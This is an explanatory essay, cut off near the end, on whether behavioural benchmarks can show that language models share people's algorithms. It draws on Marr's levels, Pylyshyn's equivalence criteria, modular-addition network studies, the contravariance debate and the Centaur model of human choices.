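# Can behavioural benchmarks show that language models think the way people do, and what experiments could test it?

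## What it means for two systems to use the same algorithm

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to estimate which word comes next, and it writes by making such estimates repeatedly. On many tasks its answers now resemble people's, but this doesn't settle whether it reaches them by the same steps. Cognitive scientists faced a similar question long before language models existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about them. Critics objected, as Dawson (2013) recounts in *Mind Body World*, that one can write a program to imitate anything, so a good imitation proves little. The central concept in this dispute is the algorithm, the sequence of operations and intermediate results by which a system gets from input to output.

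Two pupils can add 36 and 59 in different ways. One works in columns, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which gives 95. The other notices that 59 is one less than 60, adds 36 and 60 to get 96, and subtracts 1 to get 95. The two methods would also give the same answer for any other pair of numbers, but their intermediate results differ. The first pupil gets a 15 and a carried 1, while the second gets a 60 and a 96.

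The two methods also produce different mistakes. On 36 + 59, a column pupil who forgets the carry answers 85 instead of 95, while a rounding pupil who forgets the final correction answers 96. If extra steps take extra time, the methods also differ in which sums are slow. The column pupil should finish 30 + 59 sooner than 36 + 59 because it needs no carry. The rounding pupil takes the same steps for both sums and may even be slower on 30 + 59, since 90 − 1 crosses a ten and 96 − 1 does not. In general, when the second number is rounded up to the next ten, the correction crosses a ten exactly when adding the units produces no carry. A teacher may therefore be able to tell the pupils apart by their mistakes and times, though not by correct answers alone.

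### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard vocabulary for this distinction in his 1982 book *Vision*. Its first chapter, *The Philosophy and the Approach*, uses the example of a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels at which one can explain an information-processing device.

The **computational level** covers what the device computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, those conditions define addition. The **algorithmic level** covers how the numbers are represented and the procedure applied to them, for example Arabic numerals added from right to left with a carry. The **implementational level** covers the physical parts.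 A child who carries digits may be running the same algorithm as the register, but with a brain instead of wires and transistors. Our two pupils are the reverse case, since they compute the same function with the same kind of brain but use different algorithms.

The choice of representation matters because it makes some information easy to use and the rest harder to use. For example, anyone can see at once whether a number in Arabic numerals is a power of 10, but not whether it is a power of 2. The reverse is true in binary.

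Marr thought behavioural evidence could bear on the algorithmic level. He observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. In 1976 he and Tomaso Poggio proposed an algorithm for stereo vision, in which the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Perceptual experiments persuaded them that people do not use that algorithm, and similar experiments provided the best evidence for the replacement they published in 1979. Both algorithms were based on the same account of what stereo vision computes.

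### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn asked what it would take for a program to match a person at the algorithmic level. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, regardless of how they produce them. Dawson's example is PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a patient with paranoia in typed conversation. Forty psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients, and could tell the two apart no better than chance. We learn something about PARRY's replies from this result, but hardly anything about paranoia. Some early functionalists nevertheless held that explaining the mind required only an input-output match. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), this position has since drawn wide criticism.

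Strong equivalence also requires the systems to run the same algorithm on the same **functional architecture**, meaning the basic operations from which algorithms are built. Pylyshyn illustrates this with table lookup in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. A machine that can fetch a symbol by name in one basic operation needs about the same number of steps however long the table is. A machine that keeps all its symbols in one string on a tape can imitate every step of that procedure and return the same entries, but according to Pylyshyn, its number of steps grows with the square of the number of symbols stored. The second machine therefore computes the same function without directly running the same algorithm.

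Two systems can therefore be said to use the "same algorithm" only at a stated level of detail. Suppose two pupils both add 36 and 59 in columns, but one remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 while the other counts up from 6. They use the same algorithm if we describe only the columns and carries, but different ones if we also describe how they get each column's total. If the description is as coarse as "add the second number to the first", even the rounding pupil uses the same algorithm as the others. All of these descriptions are correct. A claim of sameness also has to name the system it is about, because, as Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, all three of Marr's levels apply both to a whole system and to each of its components. Their example is a game-playing program whose visual network is part of the larger agent's implementation but also has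 its own goal and algorithm.

Pylyshyn wanted a principled way to choose the level at which algorithms are compared. He proposed that an operation counts as basic only if no further representation occurs inside it. A pupil who whispers "seven, eight, nine" while adding 6 and 9 shows that this addition is not basic for her. Her silence would be much weaker evidence that it is basic, because people overlook many intermediate steps when they report how they solved a problem.

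Pylyshyn added two tests. The first is that a basic operation must not change in ways that follow rationally from a person's goals and beliefs. The second, which he called complexity equivalence, is that the resources two systems use must change in the same pattern as the input changes. Total time is irrelevant, since a fast machine and a slow one can run the same algorithm. For example, adding by counting up takes longer as the number to be added grows, but recalling the sum from memory need not. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, his class notes from 1998, Pylyshyn asks why a calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, although it adds large and small numbers equally fast. An answer has to describe the calculator's method. To explain why its printing is faint, one would instead examine its electrical and mechanical parts.

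Pylyshyn regarded complexity equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. He offered no guaranteed way to find the basic operations of human thought, and there is still no agreed list of them. It is also unclear which operations should count as basic for a language model. Its hardware multiplies and adds numbers, but one architecture can emulate another, so those operations may not be the best ones for describing its algorithms. Strict strong equivalence between a model and a person is therefore hard to specify, let alone test.

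One response is to ask for something less. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, argue that for AI Pylyshyn's standard is neither attainable nor desirable, and that weak equivalence demands too little. They define a grade in between, on which two systems match to the extent that they share seven features of process:

- producing attempts and revising them;
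- returning to the same material over time;
- tolerating uncertainty;
- responding to the material at hand;
- judging which problems are worth framing, and how;
- answering to others;
- changing as a solver through the work.

They call this grade "strong" and use "hard" for what Pylyshyn called "strong". Here, "strong" keeps Pylyshyn's meaning. They would score a solver by applying a rubric to a person's think-aloud transcript or a machine's record of steps.

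The proposal sets a standard that applies to both brains and computers without requiring a shared list of basic operations, but it leaves out intermediate results. The column pupil and the rounding pupil could have identical scores on all seven features, and so could a person and a model with no steps in common. The proposal is a reasonable way to ask whether a machine works at a problem as people do, but it cannot show whether the machine carries the 1. Antonio Lieto's Minimal Cognitive Grid, which *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) applies to models of analogy and metaphor, also replaces the yes-or-no question with degrees, but it grades how closely a system's structure resembles that of a natural mind. For the question of shared algorithms, it is more useful to keep Pylyshyn's demand for matching intermediate steps and to state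 the level at which they must match.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Even at a stated level, writers comparing models with people often shift from one claim to another. The weakest claim is that two systems compute the **same input-output function**, as both pupils do for every sum.

A different claim is that two systems **represent the same information**. This is easier to satisfy than it sounds. Whether 36 + 59 needs a carry follows from the digits, so any system that holds both numbers contains that information, and an observer with a good enough decoder could extract it even from the pupil who rounds. Dawson gives the example of a table of road distances between thirteen cities in Alberta, which lists Edmonton as 439 kilometres from Fort McMurray. The table gives no compass directions, but the statistical technique of multidimensional scaling can turn the distances into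 a map that shows them. A device that only looks up distances therefore contains information about directions that it never uses.

The claim that two systems make the **same causal use** of information bears directly on whether they use the same algorithm. If someone changed the column pupil's carried 1 to a 0 halfway through, the answer would become 85. The rounding pupil has no carry to change. Researchers can make this kind of change in an artificial network with an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal state with the one the network has on another input. Two systems that share a carry share the whole algorithm, at the level of columns, only if their other intermediate results also match and feed into one another in the same order.

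*Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on language models and the brain, notes that networks with quite different designs all develop internal states that correlate with recorded brain activity. Similar representations therefore cannot by themselves show that similar operations produce or transform them. The paper places such similarity mainly at Marr's computational level, although Marr himself put the choice of representation at the algorithmic level. If we keep the three claims separate, we don't have to settle which level is right.

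### Inside a transformer

Testing any of this on a language model requires knowing where its intermediate states are. Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its results to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running total the **residual stream**. An earlier layer can pass results to a later one only through this stream.

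A layer contains two kinds of component. **Attention heads** move information between positions. A head working at one position compares it with the positions up to that point, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of their information to the residual stream. After the text "36 + 59 =", for instance, some heads may bring information about the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, from which the answer has to come. A **feed-forward block** then transforms the vector at each position separately. In the commonest design, and leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives the vector x passes on

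x + a + f(x + a),

where a is the combined output of the attention heads and f is the feed-forward block.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each new token passes through the same number of layers, whether or not an addition problem needs a carry, so the number of layers gives no direct analogue of human thinking time.

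A language model's basic training objective is to give a high probability to the token that came next in the training text. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) stress in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that no programmer specifies the algorithms that result. If a model carries digits when adding, it acquired that procedure in training, and researchers have to discover it. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers can study these steps too, though Richardson and colleagues warn that they are at best a partial and unreliable record of the computation behind the answer.

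### What a behavioural benchmark measures

A behavioural benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score a system's outputs against correct answers or human ones. It tests only a sample of the input-output function, so even a perfect score does not establish weak equivalence, which covers all inputs. The sample can also mislead because, as Tosato and colleagues point out, developers may train a model specifically for a benchmark, or the training data may already include the test items.

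Averages can also hide evidence about which algorithm a system uses. Ku and colleagues report an older experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A procedure that simply counts letters one by one would not favour 30, but a single accuracy figure for both cases would not have shown this difference.

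Researchers disagree about how much behaviour can show. Pylyshyn argued that psychologists can get past weak equivalence with only behavioural evidence, because different kinds of behaviour play different roles. A model has to produce the answer to a sum, whereas a person's reaction time or think-aloud report is evidence about how they reached the answer. A program that printed "95" with an accurate prediction of the reaction time would not explain that time. To explain it, the program would have to take more steps on the sums that take people longer. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) argues instead that general arguments from behavioural benchmarks cannot reveal the brain's computational architecture, and that only examining brains can.

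The two positions differ little on benchmarks that score only answers, because those scores leave out the observations Pylyshyn relied on. Conclusions about people have the same weakness. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much of the evidence for symbolic algorithms in human thought loses its force now that neural networks show similar behaviour.

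## Why the same behaviour can come from different algorithms

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of the gap between behaviour and algorithm. A machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation of limited length, say an hour. A person can type only finitely many characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. In principle, programmers could list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible, and the machine could store the list. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far and prints the fourth.

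Block imagined a machine that has a sensible reply to everything but only searches for stored replies and copies them. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it.

Block answered the objection that nobody could build his machine, because the list would be far too long, by saying that his argument needs only a machine that is possible in principle. That is a fair reply if the question is what "intelligent" means, but the size of the list matters when we test a real system. A table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while a table for 20-digit numbers would need 10^40. A pupil who adds in columns needs only the sums of single digits and the rule for carrying, however long the numbers are. If a system correctly adds 20-digit numbers chosen at random, we can rule out a table of whole answers, but not rounding or any other compact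 method. A fixed benchmark of 10,000 questions is weaker evidence even against a table, because a computer can easily store 10,000 answers.

### Trading representation against process

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people who imagine an object use something like a picture or a description. John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour could not settle this, because a theorist can change the representation and still predict the same behaviour by changing the process that operates on it.

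The argument is short. Suppose that in one theory the mind holds a representation r and a process P turns it into P(r). A rival theory uses another code, and a translation f gives each r its own counterpart f(r), so that no distinction is lost and the translation can be reversed. Now let the rival's process be anything that has the same effect as translating back, applying P and translating forward again:

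f(r) → r → P(r) → f(P(r)).

For every input, the rival theory then ends in the state that corresponds to the original theory's final state, and it predicts the same response.

Mental rotation is an example. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that the time people take to judge whether two drawings show the same object increases linearly with the angle between the drawings. People may turn a mental picture at a steady rate, or they may hold a list of coordinates and update it one small angle at a time, which would produce the same linear increase. Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists could not establish which kind of representation people use.

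Pylyshyn replied in *Validating Computational Models* (1979) that timing and other constraints narrow the choice. If the rival really translates back, applies P and translates forward, it performs every step of the original theory plus two translations, so it takes longer and still contains the process it was supposed to replace. To avoid this, its defender has to posit a basic operation that does all three steps at once, and needs independent reason to think people have it. The list of coordinates has a similar problem. A computer can turn a list of coordinates through 90 degrees as quickly as through 10, so nothing about the list explains why people should work in small steps, which the theorist has added to fit the data.

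Anderson was right that a representation has no behavioural consequences until someone specifies the process that uses it. Pylyshyn's reply shows that most pairs of representation and process that give the right answers can still be ruled out, though it doesn't guarantee that only one will remain.

### How much a match is worth

If a model has the same mechanism as a person, it should behave like a person. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) that researchers often reason backwards from this, inferring that a model has the same mechanism because it behaves like a person. This is invalid. Every pupil who adds 36 and 59 correctly in columns gets 95, but a pupil who gets 95 may have used another method. Researchers can validly infer a difference in mechanism when a model doesn't behave like a person.

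A match can still be evidence, even though it is not proof. Its strength depends on how often *different* algorithms would have produced the same match. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if same algorithm) / P(match if different algorithm).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. As an illustration, suppose that a shared algorithm would certainly produce the match, and that we begin with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that a model and a person share an algorithm.

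| Share of different algorithms that would also match | Odds multiplied by | Probability of a shared algorithm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | about 1.1 | 22% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 5% | 20 | 83% |

A high score on a test that most competent methods would pass belongs near the top of the table, and adding more items of the same kind hardly helps. A pupil who rounds and makes no mistakes will get a thousand sums right, just as a pupil who works in columns will, so it would be a mistake to multiply the odds by 1.1 for each sum.

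A shared error can be much stronger evidence. Suppose that, among pupils who get 36 + 59 wrong, 40% of those who add in columns answer 85 because they forget to carry, but only 2% of those who round give that answer. Among these pupils, an answer of 85 multiplies the odds that a pupil used columns by 20.

The share in the left-hand column is an average over the rival algorithms, weighted by how plausible each one is. Block's table would match every time, but it hardly affects the average because nobody could build it. Training a model on people's answers does affect the average, because it favours any algorithm that reproduces those answers, whether or not people use it. Researchers built Centaur this way, by training a language model on people's answers in psychology experiments.

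Real comparisons are noisy, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the algorithms differ either. If behaviour would match 95% of the time with the same algorithm and 90% of the time with different ones, a match raises the odds that the algorithms are the same by about 6%, while a mismatch halves those odds. Guest and Martin describe a stronger version of this asymmetry.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

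Researchers can compare algorithms directly in small neural networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and Jacob Andreas, 2023) studied small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 59, where the count starts again at 0 after 58, much as 10 + 5 makes 3 on a clock face. It found that equally accurate networks used different algorithms.

Both methods begin by placing each number on a circle, with the number a at the angle wa for some fixed w. In the method that Zhong and colleagues call the **Clock**, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points. Because

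cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and a similar formula holds for the sine, this gives the point at the angle w(a + b), which corresponds to the answer.

In the **Pizza** method, the network averages the two points instead. On a clock face, 1 and 2 lie at 30 and 60 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 45 degrees. The numbers 5 and 10 lie at 150 and 300 degrees, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 225 degrees, exactly opposite. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and every other pair that adds up to 3 also has its midpoint on this line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer from the line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint.

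The two methods give different scores to the possible answers, even when they choose the same one. For a candidate answer c and a single circle, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 1 + 2, 0.26 for 5 + 10, and zero for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre. The networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w, so that two numbers far apart on one circle can be close together on another.

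Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza (the likelihood ratio is 1). Zhong and colleagues told their networks apart by testing whether the scores depended on a − b. They also found that modest changes to a network's design or starting weights could change which method it learned, and that some networks ran more than one method in parallel.

Two years later, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues described these solutions as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders together can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each circle narrows down the answer only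 roughly, but several circles together identify it.

This result is compatible with the earlier one. The networks share an algorithm if we describe it only as "combine several rough clues", but they differ once we include how each clue is computed, because one multiplies and the other averages. We need this finer description to explain why the scores of one network depend on a − b.

Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe proved a more general separation in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal* (2025). They studied deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights. With two layers, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x, and the hidden state in between is W₁x. For any reversible table G,

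W₂W₁ = (W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁),

so one can change the hidden state to GW₁x and undo the change in the next layer. For 36 + 59, one network might hold 36 and 59 in its two hidden units and add them. Another might hold 36 + 2 × 59 = 154 in the first unit and 59 in the second, then subtract. Both output 95, and they agree on every other sum.

Braun and colleagues also found the converse, networks with similar representations but different functions. Requiring a network to tolerate noise in its own weights forced it to use a representation specific to the task, but requiring it to generalise well or tolerate noise in its inputs did not. No score on the task would reveal that constraint on the weights. Looking inside a network doesn't remove all ambiguity either, since more than one circuit may account for the same output.

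### Whether hard tasks leave fewer solutions

Adding modulo 59 is a small task, and there may be fewer ways to solve a hard one. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins defend this idea, which they call the **contravariance principle**, in *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience, Part 2* (2024). For networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. Programmers know dozens of ways to sort a list, but there may be far fewer ways to recognise objects quickly, from any angle and in any light. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the principle implies that success on a hard task is strong evidence of a shared algorithm, because few different algorithms could achieve it.

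The original argument was informal. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of it for networks in which each layer mixes its inputs linearly and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each unit. One such function is max(t, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. They distinguish two ways the layers of two networks can match. In a **linear match**, stretching, mixing and shifting the states of one layer can turn them into those of the other. A **unit match** is stricter because each unit has to correspond to a single unit in the other network, up to a change of scale.

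Their starting result is that a linear match at two successive layers forces a unit match at the earlier layer, for every unit the task uses. The function max(t, 0) has a kink at zero, where its graph turns from flat to sloping. Stretching and mixing cannot remove a kink, so if the layers match both before and after the nonlinear step, the kinks must fall in the same places in both networks. The proof also shows how the difficulty of the task sets a minimum on how many units match. If every network of the given design needs at least m nonlinear units in a layer to solve the task, and the layer has d units, at least m/d of the units must match. For example, if a task needs 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% of them must match.

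This result does not apply to the networks that Braun and colleagues analysed. Linear layers have no kinks, so their hidden states can be recombined without changing the output.

A further theorem shows that if the layers contain no redundant units, a linear match at the last layer forces a match at the layer before, and so on back to the input. The exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They add that researchers still have to check whether real brains and networks are minimal, and whether learning steers networks towards the exceptional settings.

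These are demanding conditions for comparing a person with a language model. The theorem also assumes a linear match at the last layer, which is a much stronger condition than giving the same answers. The Clock and Pizza networks choose the same answers, but no reversible linear map connects their scores, because only the Pizza scores depend on a − b. Difficulty here means the number of nonlinear units a task requires, so an exam that people find hard may not be difficult in this sense. For transformers, the theory allows individual coordinates of the residual stream to differ even when the units inside feed-forward blocks match.

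Some evidence suggests that learning does not make language models converge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Untrained models with random weights averaged 0.864, and trained models averaged 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from shared architecture, and training made the models less alike. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

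That last finding is a weaker objection than it looks, because the contravariance principle concerns systems that *solve* a hard task. The drop in similarity after training is more troubling, although Yamins and Nayebi show that CKA can be low for two networks with the same set of units if one has more copies of some units than the other. We can't tell from either result how close a trained language model is to a person.

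### The dispute over language

In 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a debate on whether this kind of convergence extends to language. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald expect some convergence, because any system that uses language has to store words, cope with new contexts and work fast, all at once. They think so many constraints should push brains and transformers towards partly similar solutions. They propose treating language models as "model systems" that scientists can study to form hypotheses about people, much as scientists study neural networks to learn about vision.

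Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, counters that language is hard partly because it breaks down into very distinct subproblems, whereas recognising objects is a single hard problem. If he is right, the contravariance principle applies much less well to language, because each subproblem might be easy enough to have many solutions, and a system could combine those solutions in many ways.

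He adds that exceptions to convergence are easy to find. Sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Programmers can compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, by working upwards from the start or by having a procedure call itself for the two earlier numbers. Both methods give the same result, but to get the 30th number, the first needs 29 additions, while the simplest version of the second runs the procedure about 2.7 million times. The Fibonacci example is weak evidence against contravariance, since the principle allows easy tasks to have many solutions. The sharks and dolphins are a better counterexample because catching prey is hard, although the two animals also began with different bodies and senses.

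Resnik also asks us to imagine two aliens that evolved separately from humans for billions of years. They read nearly everything people have written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains. He asks why anyone would expect those brains to use human mechanisms. He uses the term "argument from amazingness" for the inference that anything which does something so human so well must work in a human way. By contrast, medical researchers choose model animals for known biological similarities. They use ferrets to study influenza, for example, because ferrets and humans have similar lung physiology.

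Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, raise a narrower worry about using language models to explain how people process sentences. In the 1960s psycholinguists tried to predict how difficult a sentence was from the number of grammatical transformations in its derivation, such as the step that turns a statement into a question. This "derivational theory of complexity" had some lasting successes but failed in enough cases to become a standard warning. Researchers now predict difficulty from the probabilities that language models give to words. Unlikely words are harder for people to process, but Nair and Phillips point out that this alone does not identify the steps people go through. The effect can come only from probabilities in a language model, but it may have other causes in people. They also cite a model that passes predictions and prediction errors between levels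 and predicts ordinary reading data about as well as language models of similar size. Nair and Resnik helped to build that model, so they have a stake in the comparison. But if two quite different algorithms fit the data equally well, whoever built them, the fit is not evidence for one over the other.

In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) dispute the claim about subproblems. They think psycholinguists have made too much of the division of language into sounds, syntax, meaning and use, and cite experiments which suggest that people process these together. They also point to similarities between the attention mechanism in transformers and some theories of working memory in sentence processing. But they concede that the possibility of convergence does not mean it has happened, and call for more work to find out whether it has.

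Their answer to the alien example is that scientists would learn a great deal from the aliens even if the mechanisms differed, just as dolphin scientists who came across sharks would have to rethink what catching prey requires. This is a good reason to study language models, but it is not evidence that they use human algorithms, because the dolphins would learn from the sharks by finding a different mechanism. The exchange therefore does not answer Resnik's main objection about shared algorithms. Whether language is one tightly constrained problem or several looser ones is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the task and on the level at which we describe the algorithm.

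### What networks do to older evidence about people

The same reasoning applies to psychologists' conclusions about the human mind. For decades, many of them argued that people must think with symbols and rules because they combine ideas systematically, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. In terms of the likelihood ratio, they assumed that a system without built-in symbols would rarely do these things. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* challenges that assumption with examples of neural networks that do all three.

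In one study, about 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Other researchers have used meta-learning, which means training a network on many related tasks in turn. Small networks trained this way then learned to use new words or infer rules from a few examples. Some of them matched people's answers more closely than purely symbolic models did, because people also depart from strict rules.

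Suppose psychologists once thought only 5% of non-symbolic systems would show such abilities, but the right figure is 50%. If a symbolic system would certainly show them, then seeing them in people multiplies the odds that the human mind uses symbols by 2 instead of 20. People may still use symbolic algorithms, and the networks may have learned to implement them too. The networks also learned from language, computer code and other data with a symbolic structure. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* takes this as a sign that symbols still describe the problem to be solved, at Marr's computational level.

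The paper therefore calls for more diagnostic tasks, which should differ from anything in the training data and put people and machines on a roughly equal footing. Researchers should compare error patterns, reaction times, uncertainty and what people can put into words, as well as accuracy.

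## How closely models match human answers and errors

The simplest way to compare a model with people is to give both the same problems and count the correct answers. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. People can solve every game. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

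The two set-ups, or harnesses, differ in what the model can carry over from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used scores from different harnesses.

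A score therefore describes a model together with its set-up. It does not show how the model solved the task, so we have to learn that from other records. Astra's notes, for example, used a compact algebraic shorthand for objects and planned moves. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels. In a third harness, which let it run code, it wrote its own solver for a maze game. ARC Prize's human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

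### Predicting what people choose

Other benchmarks score a model against what people did, whether or not they were right. Centaur, the model trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, is the most ambitious attempt so far to match them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They transcribed 160 experiments into text and called the collection Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants.

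Each transcript contains the instructions followed by one participant's whole session, trial by trial. In training, the model had to predict the text, but only its errors on the participant's responses counted. The team left Llama's weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total.

To test the model, the team gave it a transcript up to a choice and recorded the probability p that it assigned to what the participant did next. The score, called the negative log-likelihood, is the average of −log p over all choices, and lower is better. A model that always assigned a probability of 1 to the participant's choice would score 0, and one that always assigned 0.5 to each of two options would score 0.69.

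| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the test in the top row, the team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. A score of 0.44 means that a model typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, while 0.56 means 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks, in all but one experiment.

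The new story was for the **two-step task**. In the usual version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure slowly change. Suppose a ship makes one of its rare flights and the player finds treasure. A player who repeats choices that led to treasure will take the same ship again, which psychologists call model-free learning. A player who considers where the ships usually go will switch to the other one, because it is more likely to reach that planet. This is called model-based learning. Psych-101 included the spaceship version, but the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets.

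The three-option test used a game in which people choose repeatedly between sources of reward. The specialised model did badly, scoring 0.98, but the team had fitted its parameters to a two-option game and applied them unchanged, so its score is a poor standard for judging Centaur. Llama's 0.62 is a better one, and Centaur clearly beat that too.

Centaur also had the advantage of adapting to each participant's earlier responses in the session, whereas the specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody. The team's checks suggest this matters. For two experiments, they estimated the best any model could do if it treated each choice separately, and Centaur did better. When they made it predict each response without the participant's other responses, it only matched the specialised models.

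### Predicting a choice and producing one

Musslick (2025) distinguishes predicting a participant's next response from generating a whole sequence of responses without a participant to follow. A model can do the first well and the second badly. For example, someone who keeps pressing the left button has probably learned that it is rewarded more often, so a model can predict the next press by copying the last few, without learning anything about the rewards itself.

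Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the transcript. In the two-option game, it earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people. It also explored options it was uncertain about to a similar degree, which many language models fail to do. In the two-step task, some of its simulated players were model-free, some model-based and some mixed, as is true of people. In another experiment, participants predicted the moves of people or of an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur was right about the people 64% of the time but about the agent only 35% of the time. The original participants had also predicted people more accurately than the agent.

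These simulations are better evidence than the prediction scores, because Centaur had no human choices to copy. But they cover only three kinds of experiment, and they compare groups rather than individuals. A model could produce the right mixture of model-free and model-based players without going through the steps that either kind of player uses.

The team also claims less than some of the publicity and criticism suggests. They describe Centaur as a model that can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language", and they report that it predicts response times and that training brought its internal states closer to human brain activity. But they present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and leave the theory itself to future research. They don't claim to have shown that Centaur and people use the same algorithm, although calling it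 a "foundation model of human cognition" invites that reading.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

If Centaur works through an experiment as a participant would, it should need instructions that explain the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. But Centaur might have inferred the missing information from the rest of the transcript.

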